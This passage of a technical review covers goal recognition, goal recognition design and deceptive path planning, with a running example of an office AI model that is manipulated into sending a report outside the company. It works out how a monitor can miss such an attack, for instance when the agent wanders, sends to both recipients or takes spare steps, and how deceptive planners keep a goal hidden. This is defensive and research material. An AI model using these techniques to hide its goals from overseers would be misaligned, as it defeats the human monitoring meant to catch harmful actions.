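The designer chooses γ, and a higher value makes confidence fall faster. In the 2010 method, the designer instead picks β in advance, and Ramírez's code sets it to 1. Masters and Sardina also removed the "1 +" from the 2010 formula, leaving a likelihood proportional to exp(−β × Δ). They proved that the 2010 formula raises the leading goal's probability when an agent wastes the same number of steps with respect to every goal.

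They showed the effect on a grid with three goals. An agent heads efficiently for the first goal, then starts walking in circles partway there, returning to the same point each time. With β fixed at 0.1, the 2010 formula gives the first goal a probability of 42% when the agent first reaches that point and 48% on the tenth visit, although the circling is no evidence of where the agent is going. With the rationality measure and γ = 2, the probability falls from 98% on the first visit to 58% on the second and 34% on the tenth, when the three goals are almost equally probable.

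On a second path, the agent zigzags between the goals. The 2010 formula with β = 1 assigns the third goal a probability of 98% at one turn and the first goal more than 99% two turns later. The revised formula assigns them 63% and 60% at the same points. By the end of the path, its probabilities for the most and least likely goals differ by only seven percentage points.

The rationality measure never changes the ranking of the goals, so it can't move the true goal to first place. Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, tested how much this matters with 30 people who steered a vehicle across grid maps. When the players went straight to their goals, a recogniser with β fixed at 1 gave the true goal an average probability of 62%. When the researchers told them to choose routes that would deceive an observer, the average fell to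 35%. With the rationality measure, the figures were lower, at 57% and 34%. In a second study, with the board game Ticket to Ride, the measure made no difference.

The comparison is a little unfair to Masters and Sardina, who meant the measure to moderate predictions and warn of possible deception, whereas Le and colleagues scored the probability of the true goal. But it shows that an observer who suspects deception still needs other evidence to find the goal. When Le and colleagues added data about where Ticket to Ride players looked, the average probability of the true goal rose from 12% to 59%, even though those players knew that their opponents could see their gaze and tried to mislead them. Since 2017, researchers have designed route planners that hide their goals from cost-based observers.

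### When people become suspicious

People also have to decide when odd behaviour is a threat, though they don't compute costs. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested how they do this by showing 30 participants animations of warehouse robots, hospital robots, and trucks and planes carrying chemicals. Some goals were safe and others were dangerous, such as a robot touching an MRI scanner. Participants could mark an agent as suspicious and then stop it, or declare it safe.

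Some agents went straight to a safe or dangerous goal. The others approached a dangerous goal in one of three indirect ways. A loitering agent went most of the way and then moved randomly. An obfuscating agent kept a safe goal about as probable as the dangerous one. A deceptive agent went halfway, detoured to a random place as if that were its goal, and repeated the pattern.

| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Average steps before marking | Average distance from a dangerous goal when marked |
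|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Straight to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Deception | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 |

Hiding the goal delayed suspicion but rarely prevented it. Obfuscating and deceptive agents also got closer to the dangerous goal before anyone marked them. Loitering kept people in doubt the longest, with about eight steps between marking the agent and stopping it, compared with two to five for the other dangerous behaviours.

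The participants had good reason to be suspicious, because the researchers had told them that somebody might have manipulated some of the robots, and four out of five behaviours led towards a dangerous goal. Someone watching an office assistant would see far fewer attacks. If 1% of runs were attacks and people marked the same shares of safe and deceptive behaviour as in this study, only about 4% of the runs they marked would be attacks. People expecting few attacks would probably mark fewer safe runs, but they might also miss more dangerous ones.

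### The report example in numbers

The same problem arises when a program watches the office assistant. Goal U is to send the report to the manager, and goal A is to send it outside the company. Suppose A has a prior probability of 1% and U has 99%. Suppose also that the likelihood of the observed actions O under a goal G is proportional to exp(−β × extra cost). The extra cost is c(G, O) − c(G), the number of steps the observed actions add to the shortest plan for G.

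After `search` and `read_ext`, goal A has no extra cost, because these actions begin one of its cheapest plans. Goal U has an extra cost of 1, because no four-step plan for U contains `read_ext`. At β = 1 the probability of A is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × exp(−1)) ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7%. At β = 5 it is about 60%. The original 2010 formula gives lower figures, 1.8% and 43%.

| Actions observed | Extra cost for U | Extra cost for A | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 5 |
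|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search`, `read_any`, `summarise` | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| `search`, `read_int` | 0 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.007% |
| `search`, `read_ext` | 1 | 0 | 2.7% | 60% |
| `search`, `read_any`, `summarise`, `send_ext` | 1 | 0 | 2.7% | 60% |
| `search`, `read_any`, `summarise`, `send_ext`, `send_int` | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |

In the first row, the attack is one step from success but has produced no evidence. In the fourth row, the report has left the company, yet at β = 1 the probability of A is still only 2.7%. The method measures how inefficient an action is, and sending the report to an outsider adds only one step for an assistant that still intends to send it to the manager.

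In the last row, the assistant has sent the report to both recipients. Each send is a wasted step for the other goal, so the two cancel out and the probability of A returns to 1%. The observer can correct this by replacing A with the combined goal of sending the report both inside and outside. The five actions are a lowest-cost plan for that goal, so the probability of an attack goes back to 2.7% or 60%.

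Landmarks don't solve the problem either. Each goal has five single-fact landmarks; those for U are found, text, summary, may send inside and sent inside. After the first three actions in the top row, the agent has achieved four of the five for both U and A. After `search` and `read_ext`, it has achieved three for A and two for U, so the method picks A. The scores don't take prior probabilities into account, so the method would pick A whether attacks made up half of all runs or one in a million.

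The rationality measure stays at 1 after `read_ext` because the assistant is acting efficiently towards A. If an attacker made the assistant wander instead, β would fall and the probability of A would drift back towards its prior of 1%. The observer would have to treat the low measure itself as a warning, because the probability of A would be too low to serve as one.

If A has a prior of 1%, it becomes more likely than U only when the extra cost for U exceeds the extra cost for A by more than ln(99) / β steps. At β = 1 that means at least five steps, and the difference here is only one. A rarer attack needs even stronger evidence. With a prior of 0.1%, `read_ext` raises the probability of A to only 13% at β = 5.

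The observer can't fix this by choosing a high β, because β has to match how the planner actually behaves. If a planner often takes unnecessary steps, another one is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose the observer assumes β = 5 but the planner behaves as if β were 1. The observer will then report a 60% chance of an attack whenever it sees `read_ext`, but only about one in 37 of those runs will be an attack. Weighting the probability by the harm, as Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka did with the suitcase, might still justify stopping the assistant each time, but the company would then interrupt about 36 honest runs for every attack it stopped.

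## From 2014: changing the environment so that goals show early

The methods described so far take the environment as it is. If two goals begin with the same actions, no recogniser can tell them apart until the actions differ, which in the office example can be as late as the final send. In goal recognition design, the designer changes the environment beforehand so that any agent acting in it has to show its goal sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced the problem in *Goal Recognition Design*.

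Their example is an airport hall. Passengers enter at one point and walk to the domestic gates at the far left or the international gates at the far right. They move one square at a time, forwards or sideways, and either destination is six steps away. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, and until then security staff can't tell which gates they are heading for. A single barrier in front of the entrance makes everyone turn left or right at the first step, which shows staff where they are going. Nobody has to walk further, because every route already included sideways steps.

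Keren and colleagues call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it begins an optimal plan for at least two different goals. Worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, is the length of the longest such sequence:

wcd = max |π| over all non-distinctive sequences π

where |π| is the number of actions in π. The barrier cuts the airport's wcd from 4 to 0. In the office example the wcd is 3, because `search`, `read_any` and `summarise` begin an optimal plan both for sending the report to the manager (goal U) and for sending it outside the company (goal A).

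Once an agent has taken more actions than the wcd, at most one goal is still compatible with what it has done. This is guaranteed only if the agent follows an optimal plan, every action has a predictable outcome, and the observer sees everything. Most later work relaxes one or more of these assumptions. Researchers still use the wcd outside design problems. *WoRD* (2026), which infers a moving agent's destination from noisy measurements, cites a large wcd as a reason a destination can stay ambiguous for a long time.

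### Computing the wcd with two imagined agents

One way to find the wcd is to build every possible sequence of actions, one action at a time. The search can drop a sequence as soon as it becomes distinctive, since no later action can make it ambiguous again. It still has to solve a planning problem for each remaining goal every time it extends a sequence.

Keren and colleagues' faster method, latest-split, turns the calculation into one planning task with two imagined agents. Both start in the same state, but each has its own goal and its own copy of every fact. At first they can only act jointly, taking the same action at the same time. A zero-cost action called DoSplit ends this phase, and from then on each agent acts alone. If an ordinary action costs 1, a joint action costs 2 − ε, slightly less than two separate ones. The lowest-cost solution therefore keeps the agents together for as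 long as possible, and the number of joint actions before DoSplit is the wcd.

The discount ε must be too small to tempt either agent off its optimal route. A detour costs at least 1, so the total discount has to stay below 1. Two agents can't share more steps than the cheaper of their goals requires, so it is enough to keep ε below 1 divided by that goal's cost. In the office example both goals cost 4, which puts the limit at 1/4. With ε = 0.2, the possibilities compare as follows:

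- Splitting after `search` costs (2 − 0.2) + 6 = 7.8.
- Splitting after `search`, `read_any` and `summarise` costs 3 × (2 − 0.2) + 2 = 7.4.

The planner chooses the second and reports a wcd of 3. If ε were above 1, the optimal solution would take both agents through both sends, and the method would wrongly report a wcd of 5 for optimal agents.

With more than two goals, the method runs once for each pair and takes the largest result. Keren and colleagues compared the two methods on 710 problems built from Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test domains. Average times per domain ranged from 0.4 to 27.5 seconds for latest-split and from 7.4 to 59.6 seconds for the step-by-step search.

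### Choosing which actions to remove

The 2014 method changes the environment only by removing actions, as the barrier removes one move. It searches for the lowest possible wcd, then for the smallest set of removals that achieves it. The removals must not lengthen the shortest route to any goal. Without this rule, a designer could make goals obvious by forcing everyone who uses the environment to take long detours.

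Trying every combination of removals soon becomes impractical, so Keren and colleagues prune the search in two ways. They consider removing only actions in the two plans that set the current wcd, because removing any other action leaves those plans and their shared beginning intact. They also abandon a combination as soon as it raises the cost of reaching a goal, because further removals can't lower that cost.

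In the office example, the two plans that set the wcd consist of `search`, `read_any` and `summarise`, followed by one of the two sends. The assistant needs `search` and `summarise` for both goals and each send for one of them, so `read_any` is the only one of these actions the company can remove without making a goal unreachable. If it does, reaching U still takes four steps with `read_int`, and reaching A still takes four with `read_ext`. The two plans now share only `search`, so the wcd falls from 3 to 1. It can't fall to 0, because every plan must begin with `search`.

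On the test problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each, the pruned search gave these results:

| Domain | Searches completed | Problems with a lower wcd | Average reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 95% | 21% | 3.45 |
| Second grid domain | 85% | 47% | 3.36 |
| Deliveries | 86% | 14% | 3.46 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 63% | 9% | 1 |

In one grid problem, removing a single move cut the wcd from 4 to 0. But in most problems, the search found no removal that helped. Some environments have no spare routes to remove, and any actions that two goals share are needed for both.

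The rule about costs protects the attacker's goal, A, as much as the user's. If nobody in the company ever had to send a report outside, the company could remove `send_ext` and make A impossible. Goal recognition design is useful when honest users sometimes pursue A too, so the company has to keep the tool but wants to know early which task is under way. Removing `read_any` restricts the agent's tools, as some agent designs from 2025 and 2026 also do.

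### Agents that don't take the shortest route

A wcd of 0 is of little use if passengers don't take the shortest route. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015) gave agents a budget of extra steps. With a budget of b, an agent may follow any plan for goal G that costs no more than c(G) + b, where c(G) is the cost of an optimal plan. A larger budget can never lower the wcd, because it only adds to the plans an agent may follow.

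Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) worked out the effect on the airport in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*. With two spare steps, the wcd is 6 and the single barrier doesn't reduce it. A passenger can step left, walk forward past the barrier, step back to the middle and continue to the far end. After these six steps, both sets of gates are two steps away. The airport needs three barriers to reduce the wcd to 0.

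A small discount no longer keeps the imagined agents to permissible plans, so the 2015 version of latest-split gives each agent a clock and requires it to use exactly its optimal number of steps plus its budget. An agent that reaches its goal early can idle for the remaining steps. In tests with four spare steps per agent, removing up to four actions lowered the wcd in 35% to 61% of the problems in three domains. In the delivery domain, where both limits were two instead of four, the share was 87%. These shares are higher than in 2014, but each of the new problems had only two goals, and the delivery tasks were easier.

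The 2015 paper also covers bounded deception, a special case that is closer to an attack. Only agents pursuing a particular sensitive goal have spare steps, which they use to imitate an optimal agent with a different goal. The wcd then measures how long the imitation can last while still letting the agent reach the sensitive goal within its budget. But the budget is an assumption about the attacker, and an attacker willing to take one more step may defeat the design.

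The wcd is harder to calculate when actions have uncertain outcomes. An agent then follows a policy, which specifies an action for each state, instead of a fixed list of steps. *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes* (Wayllace et al., 2016) extends the wcd to such actions. The wcd becomes the highest expected cost the agent can incur while its goal is still ambiguous. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) adds agents that make mistakes, allowing a policy to contain up to u suboptimal actions.

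They also measure worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) using each action's cost to the observer, which may differ from its cost to the agent. For example, an agent might use the same amount of fuel for one long move as for several short ones, but an observer who wants to know the goal quickly prefers the single move.

Earlier algorithms for uncertain outcomes merged all the ambiguous behaviour into one model and looked for its highest expected cost. This fails once agents can make mistakes. One policy may take the agent from A to B, and another may take it from B back to A. The merged model then contains an endless loop with an infinite cost, although no single policy follows it. Wayllace and Yeoh had to list the possible policies and evaluate each separately, which takes much more computation. To keep the list manageable, their program leaves out any policy whose expected cost is more than five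 times the optimum, so it misses very roundabout behaviour that a patient attacker might choose.

### What the observer can see

If the observer misses some actions, different plans can look the same. In their 2019 paper, Keren and colleagues compare what the sensors report instead of what the agent does. A path is non-distinctive if at least one of the reports it might produce could also come from a path to another goal. In a version of the airport where some squares have no sensor, a passenger can take one step unseen even with the barrier in place, so the wcd is 1. Adding a sensor next to the entrance brings it back to 0.

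The office example has the same weakness. If the log records only that the assistant read the report, and not which of the three read actions it used, removing `read_any` leaves the wcd at 3, because both goals still produce the entries "search", "read" and "summarise" before the sends differ. The company would have to record the type of read as well as restrict it.

Keren and colleagues also warn that their calculations may not hold for Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 probabilistic recogniser. The calculations assume that a distinctive sequence of actions stays distinctive whatever the agent does next. But with a recogniser that ranks goals by extra cost, later actions can cancel earlier evidence, as happened when the office assistant sent the report to both recipients.

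### Redesign for other purposes

An observer may need to know how an agent intends to reach its goal as well as what the goal is. *Plan Recognition Design* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) addresses this need. The researchers returned to plan libraries and removed recipes from them, whereas Keren and colleagues removed actions. Their measure, worst-case plan distinctiveness, is the largest number of observations that can fit two different plans, even if both plans serve the same goal. In their football example, a player can defend by running and then blocking, or attack either by running and kicking in any order or by blocking and then kicking. A teammate who sees the player run first can't tell which plan the player is following until the next action, so the measure is 1.

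For a whole library, this measure is never lower than the wcd, because anyone who has identified the plan also knows the goal. The measures were always equal in two of the three domains that Mirsky and colleagues tested. A measure based on plans suits plan manipulation better, because an agent can pursue the user's own goal throughout an attack, as with the false office rule about an outside reviewer.

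*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) treats all these tasks as one problem. Its program first uses a planner to list the optimal plans for every goal. It then searches for actions to remove and scores each new environment by the measure the designer has chosen. It finds the wcd just by comparing the beginnings of the listed plans, without solving new planning problems. On problems that both methods improved, the program was about 100 times faster than latest-split. In one grid domain, it took an average of 1.1 seconds to find its best solution, while latest-split took 119.9.

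Pozanco and colleagues tested 300 environments with three to five goals each. Despite its speed, the program improved only about 16% of them within 15 minutes on the measures for revealing or hiding goals and plans. It didn't lower the wcd of any delivery problem. They tested only optimal agents. They also capped the list at 1,000 plans, so the program could miss a longer shared beginning in an environment with more plans than that.

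The same program can help agents hide their goals. Pozanco and colleagues measure how well a layout does this by the fewest steps an agent can take before an observer can tell two goals apart. An open hall like the airport scores 0, even though its wcd is 4, because an agent that turns at the first step reveals its goal. Removing four moves forces every agent to walk four steps straight ahead, which raises the score to 4.

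They suggest this for people who want privacy under constant monitoring, but it would also help an attacker who controls some of the tools. If the office assistant lost `read_int` and `read_ext` instead of `read_any`, both goals would still take four steps, and every run would look the same until the final send. A company might make this change without meaning to hide the goals, because one general tool is simpler to maintain than two narrow ones.

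### Learning how agents behave

A budget of spare steps treats all small detours as equally possible, but people make some mistakes much more often than others. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption that agents act optimally with a model of their behaviour. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents Using Machine Learning*. The model can be a formula, such as one for an agent that overvalues immediate rewards, or a neural network trained on people's choices.

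Their method first calculates the wcd of 150,000 random grids for the chosen model of behaviour, then trains a second neural network to predict the wcd from the layout. To redesign a grid, it uses the network's gradient to estimate which single change would lower the wcd most, makes that change and repeats. It can unblock squares as well as block them. The 2014 pruned search did not finish any problem on 13 by 13 grids within an hour. The new method lowered the wcd further than greedy searches that picked the best single change each time.

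To learn how people move, Kasumba and colleagues had 200 online workers play 15 navigation games each on 6-by-6 grids. They trained a network on about 70,000 decisions by 160 of the workers. It predicted the next move correctly 84% of the time for 20 workers whose games they hadn't used in training or tuning. Predictions based on the assumption that people take a shortest path were right only 71% of the time.

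Kasumba and colleagues then recruited another 200 workers to test the redesigned grids. Each worker navigated 30 grids, either the originals or versions redesigned by one of three methods. The researchers counted how many actions workers with different goals had in common. Redesign based on the learned model generally led to the fewest shared actions, and it helped a Bayesian recogniser infer the goal from part of a route. This is good evidence that designing for actual behaviour works better than designing for perfect agents. But the methods could make up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares, which is a much heavier intervention than one barrier in an airport.

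The learned version also loses the guarantee, because Kasumba and colleagues calculate the wcd by comparing the model's predicted routes for each goal, whereas the 2014 definition covers every optimal plan. A low score means only that typical agents will show their goals early. Kasumba and colleagues also assume that behaviour doesn't change over time, but an attacker who knows the design can deliberately behave differently. Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021) studied an online form of redesign in *Active Goal Recognition Design*, which they place between passive recognition and a two-player game.

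### The report example with steps to spare

Removing `read_any` works for an assistant that always takes a shortest plan. If the assistant may take one extra step and `read_any` is available, the plan `search`, `read_any`, `summarise`, `send_int`, `send_ext` is permissible for both U and A, since it achieves both and is only one step longer than necessary. The wcd is then 5, the length of the whole plan, so an observer who sees every step still can't tell which goal the assistant has.

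After the removal, the two goals can share at most two steps. The assistant can begin with `search` and `read_int` and still reach A in five steps by continuing with `read_ext`, `summarise` and `send_ext`. If it summarises before switching to `read_ext`, it has to summarise again, because `read_ext` deletes the existing summary. The plan then takes six steps, one more than the budget allows.

This improvement depends on the two permissions excluding each other. If `read_int` and `read_ext` deleted nothing, the assistant could use both, summarise once and then choose either send action, so plans for the two goals would share four steps instead of two. The table gives the wcd for different numbers of spare steps. "Never" means that a single permissible plan achieves both goals.

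| Spare steps | With `read_any` | Without `read_any` | Without `read_any`, if the permissions don't exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | never | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | never | 3 | never |
| 3 | never | never | never |

With three spare steps, the assistant can complete the user's task with `read_int` and then read, summarise and send the report again for the attacker, taking seven steps in total. A language-model agent can easily take three unnecessary steps, so the removal alone can't guarantee that the goal will show. But it forces the attacker to use a longer plan, in which the assistant visibly reads the report a second time with a different permission.

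The removal also increases the number of steps from five to seven for honest users who want to send the report both to the manager and outside the company. If the company counts sending it to both as a separate goal, the removal breaks the rule that no goal may take more steps to reach than before.

Even when an assistant is too erratic for any guarantee, the new environment gives a probabilistic observer earlier evidence of an attack. Suppose again that 1% of runs are attacks, and that the observer sees every action and weighs each goal by exp(−β × extra cost). With `read_any` available, an attack can reach the point of sending without raising the probability of A above 1%. Without it, an attack that takes the shortest route must use `search`, `read_ext` and `summarise` first. Reaching U from there takes three more steps, for a total of six and an extra cost of 2. The probability of A before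 the report leaves the company is then about 6.9% at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 5.

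## From 2017: planning routes that hide their goal

An agent that knows how an observer ranks goals can choose a route that reaches its own goal while keeping the observer from working out what that goal is. This is called deceptive path planning, and *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) formalised the problem. In its example, a convoy is driving an important person to one of five destinations, and an observer wants to know which one in time to send an assassin there.

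Masters and Sardina assume that the observer uses the cost-based recogniser of 2010, in a simplified form that needs only the agent's starting point s and current position n. For each goal g, the observer works out how much the remaining cost has changed since the start:

change(g) = c(n, g) − c(s, g)

where c is the cost of the cheapest route. The goal with the lowest figure is the most probable, provided that all goals were equally probable at the start. The route by which the agent reached n doesn't matter, so the agent can map the probabilities for every position before it sets out.

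### When a step deceives

A step is truthful if it leaves the true goal more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. Masters and Sardina borrow two terms from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley's theory of deception in war and magic. Dissimulation means hiding the true goal, so that at least one other goal looks no less probable. Simulation means showing a false goal, so that a decoy looks strictly more probable than the true goal. Every deceptive step therefore involves dissimulation, and some also involve simulation.

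An agent cannot hide its goal to the end of its route, because the observer eventually sees it stop. The last deceptive point is the last point on a route at which the true goal does not look the most likely. Masters and Sardina locate this point by the shortest remaining distance to the goal instead of by counting steps, because an agent that circles a decoy deceives for longer but gets no closer to its goal before the observer recognises it.

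The layout limits how close the agent can get. Let a be the cost from the start to the true goal, b the cost from the start to the decoy, and c the cost between the two goals. Suppose the agent is on a shortest route between the goals, at distance r from the true one and c − r from the decoy. The goals are equally probable there if r − a = (c − r) − b, which gives

r = (a + c − b) / 2

With several decoys, the smallest r applies. When the agent is closer than r to its true goal, that goal is the most probable, whatever route the agent took. Masters and Sardina call r the radius of maximum probability. Where no position lies at exactly distance r, the formula gives a lower limit for the radius.

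### A grid with two goals

For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a seven-by-seven grid and can't move diagonally. Its true goal is the top right corner and the decoy is the top left corner. Both are nine steps from the start and six steps from each other, so r = (9 + 6 − 9) / 2 = 3.

If the grid is open, deception adds no steps to the route. The agent walks straight up the middle column, and both goals stay equally probable for six steps. It then turns right and reaches its goal in nine steps total, the minimum.

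Now let a wall fill the middle column except for its top and bottom squares.

| Route | Total steps | Distance left at the last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|
| Up the right side of the wall | 9 | 9 |
| Up the left side of the wall, then right along the top | 11 | 3 |
| To the decoy, then right along the top | 15 | 3 |

The wall works like the barrier in the airport. It makes an agent on a shortest route reveal its goal at the first step, but an agent can defeat it by taking two extra steps. If the likelihood of each goal is proportional to exp(−change), an observer watching the agent climb the left side gives the decoy a probability of 88%. Masters and Sardina point out that redesigning an environment can make deception easier, because it lets an agent head unmistakably for a false goal sooner.

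A defender can calculate r in advance to find out how much warning to expect. In this grid, guards who need five steps' notice will be too late if the agent plans well. The defender could gain time by moving harmless destinations further from the sensitive one, which increases c.

The formula assumes equal priors, which favours the defender. If the observer initially gives the true goal a probability of only 1%, that probability is still 36% when the agent is one square away. The last deceptive point is then next to the goal, even for an agent that takes the honest route.

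### The price of a hidden route

Masters and Sardina compared four deceptive strategies with the shortest route on 50 problems with three decoys each, drawn from video game maps. The tipping point in the table is the position at distance r from the true goal where a decoy is still as probable as the true goal. The percentages give the share of routes still deceptive at 50% and 90% of the way to the radius.

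| Strategy | Average route cost | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 40% | 22% |
| To a decoy, then to the goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| To the tipping point, then to the goal | 245.2 | 76% | 62% |
| The same, favouring the decoy where routes tie | 245.6 | 72% | 68% |
| The same, avoiding every truthful position | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Visiting a decoy first made the route 74% longer than the shortest one, but the last strategy hid the goal just as well with a route only 15% longer. An observer who expects a deceptive agent to wander obviously off course would probably miss the smaller detour.

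The decoy-first strategy also has a weakness against people, who realise that a destination was false once the agent has passed through it without stopping. The recogniser uses only the agent's position, so it doesn't rule out that destination. In the walled grid, an observer who ruled out visited destinations would identify the true goal with five steps left instead of two.

### Exaggeration and ambiguity as costs

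Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, extended deception to actions with uncertain outcomes. Their planner gives each position a cost based on the observer's probabilities P at that position. It then finds the policy with the lowest expected total cost among those that reach the true goal G* as reliably as possible. One cost produces exaggeration, in which the agent pretends to head for a decoy:

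f = 1 + P(G*) − the highest P(G) among the false goals

The other produces ambiguity, in which the agent keeps all the goals about equally likely:

f = Σ |P(G) − P(G′)|, summed over every ordered pair of goals

The walled grid shows how the two costs differ:

| Position | P(G*) | Exaggeration cost | Ambiguity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the wall, on the left | 12% | 0.24 | 1.52 |
| Middle of the top row | 50% | 1 | 0 |
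| Next to the wall, on the right | 88% | 1.76 | 1.52 |

The exaggeration cost, summed over all the positions before the goal, is about 15 for the honest nine-step route and 7 for the 11-step route on the left. Solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, gives the best policy. Solving a second linear program gives the quickest of the equally deceptive policies, since the agent could otherwise linger wherever the cost is zero. Discounting positions far from the start makes longer detours more attractive.

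The planner must be given the observer's priors and how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. If the observer expects nearly random behaviour, it can neither recognise the agent's goal nor be misled about it, because every goal stays equally probable whatever the agent does. The planner then takes the shortest route.

Savas and colleagues tested exaggeration on people recruited online, who saw part of a route and guessed the goal. In the first study, 320 people saw routes through a 9-by-9 grid with two goals. The new planner caused wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as an earlier method that improves a route by small local changes. Masters and Sardina's decoy-first strategy also did well.

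In the second study, 240 people saw a map with four goals. The decoy-first strategy picked the decoy nearest the true goal, and the resulting route was the shortest one. The new planner deceived people significantly more often. It was no better than the local method at preventing a correct first guess, but better at keeping the true goal out of people's first two guesses.

A deadline can rule out deception. On a map of Manhattan with real travel times, Savas and colleagues required the agent to have at least an 80% probability of arriving on time. The agent drove towards the decoy first when it had 40 minutes, but took the shortest route when it had 30. A defender who can impose a tight limit on time or steps can therefore reduce the agent's scope for deception, except on an open grid, where the shortest route may already hide the goal.

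### Deceiving without a map

The planners above calculate route costs from a model of the environment. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, replaced these costs with values that an agent can learn by trial and error. For each possible goal g, the agent learns a function Q_g(s, a), the reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues g. The observer's extra-cost calculation becomes

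Δ_g = Σ (Q_g(s, a) − the highest Q_g available in s)

summed over the actions so far. It is zero if every action was the best one for g, and negative otherwise.

Their ambiguity method considers only actions that make progress towards the true goal. It picks the one that leaves the observer's probabilities most even, and ignores decoys that have stopped being plausible. Without that last rule, the agent zigzags to keep every decoy plausible. Their irrationality method scores each action by a weighted sum of its value for the true goal and a measure of how little sense the behaviour makes for any goal.

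Liu and colleagues tested ambiguous and irrational routes on 40 route-planning layouts and ten maps from the game Pac-Man. They scored each route by the probability of the leading false goal minus that of the true one, averaged over the route. Honest routes scored −0.24, ambiguous routes −0.16, and irrational routes −0.13 or −0.009, depending on the weight. All the averages were negative, so the true goal usually still looked the most likely, but by a smaller margin than on honest routes. At the higher weight, irrational routes were sometimes more than four times as long as honest ones, while ambiguity added much less length.

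They also showed parts of the routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of a route, the participants did little better than chance even when the agent was honest, presumably because they suspected that the obvious destination was a decoy. After three quarters, the deceptive agents were still misleading them on average despite the warning, although the recognition program by then ranked the true goal as most likely.

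### Deception beyond routes

Agents can also deceive in tasks that have no map, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2023) presents three ways to build deceptive plans for such tasks. The first uses landmarks of the kind that Pereira and colleagues' recogniser counts. The agent can complete a decoy goal that shares many landmarks with the true goal, or achieve only the shared landmarks before turning to the rest. The second takes the agent through a centroid, a state from which the average cost of reaching the goals is lowest. The third takes it through a minimum covering state, from which the highest cost of reaching any of the goals is as low as possible.

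They count an action as truthful if it could begin an optimal plan for the true goal from the current state, even if it would suit other goals equally well. In the office example, if the assistant's goal is to send the report outside, `search`, `read_any` and `summarise` are all truthful by this definition. With equal priors, all three are deceptive under Masters and Sardina's definition, which is more useful to a defender because a defender can't act on a truthful step that fits an innocent goal just as well.

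Price and colleagues score a plan by dividing the share of its actions that are deceptive by the share of the plan taken up by detours. In one puzzle with keys and padlocks, the shortest plan takes 24 actions. Completing the most similar decoy first takes 48, of which 14 are deceptive, for a score of 0.58. Achieving only the shared landmarks first takes 30, of which four are deceptive, for a score of 0.67. The 30-action plan scores higher because it has more deceptive actions for each action it adds to the shortest plan.

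They also tested the plans on two recognisers, one of which uses landmarks. The table gives the share of each plan during which the recogniser did not rank the true goal first, averaged over ten problems per domain. The covering state here is the one for the true goal and the goal closest to the start.

| Domain | Plan | Average cost | Misled, without landmarks | Misled, with landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
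| Grid with keys | Shortest | 6.8 | 72% | 31% |
| | Via covering state | 8.2 | 85% | 75% |
| | Decoy first | 14.0 | 92% | 83% |
| Blocks | Shortest | 8.0 | 54% | 33% |
| | Via covering state | 12.0 | 65% | 41% |
| | Decoy first | 17.7 | 87% | 79% |
| Deliveries | Shortest | 13.7 | 44% | 40% |
| | Via covering state | 16.0 | 69% | 54% |
| | Decoy first | 21.3 | 90% | 91% |

Landmarks helped the recogniser a lot with honest plans but much less with decoy-first plans, because an agent that completes a decoy does achieve the decoy's landmarks. The two recognisers also often ranked the wrong goal highest early on when the agent was simply following a shortest plan, so a wrong early ranking is not a sign of deception.

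### An observer who can block the way

A recogniser is useful only if somebody can act on its conclusions. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, let the observer place an obstacle at one of several points. The observer picks the intervention i with the highest expected cost to the agent:

i* = the i that maximises Σ P(G) × J(i, G)

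where J(i, G) is the agent's cost of reaching goal G after intervention i. The agent doesn't need to hide its goal completely, as long as the observer picks the wrong obstacle.

Suppose one obstacle adds ten steps to the route to the true goal and another adds six steps to the route to a decoy. If the observer considers both goals equally likely, it expects the obstacles to cause delays of 5 and 3 steps respectively, so it blocks the true goal. If the agent can lower the observer's probability for the true goal below 37.5%, the observer blocks the decoy instead and the agent isn't delayed.

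Suttle and colleagues adapted exaggeration and ambiguity to this setting. With exaggeration, the agent minimises the cost of the obstacle it expects the observer to choose. With ambiguity, it minimises the highest cost that the observer expects from any obstacle. They compared these with the methods of Savas and colleagues and with a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle. On one of the two test grids, the older methods sent the agent on detours to confuse the observer about goals that no obstacle could affect.

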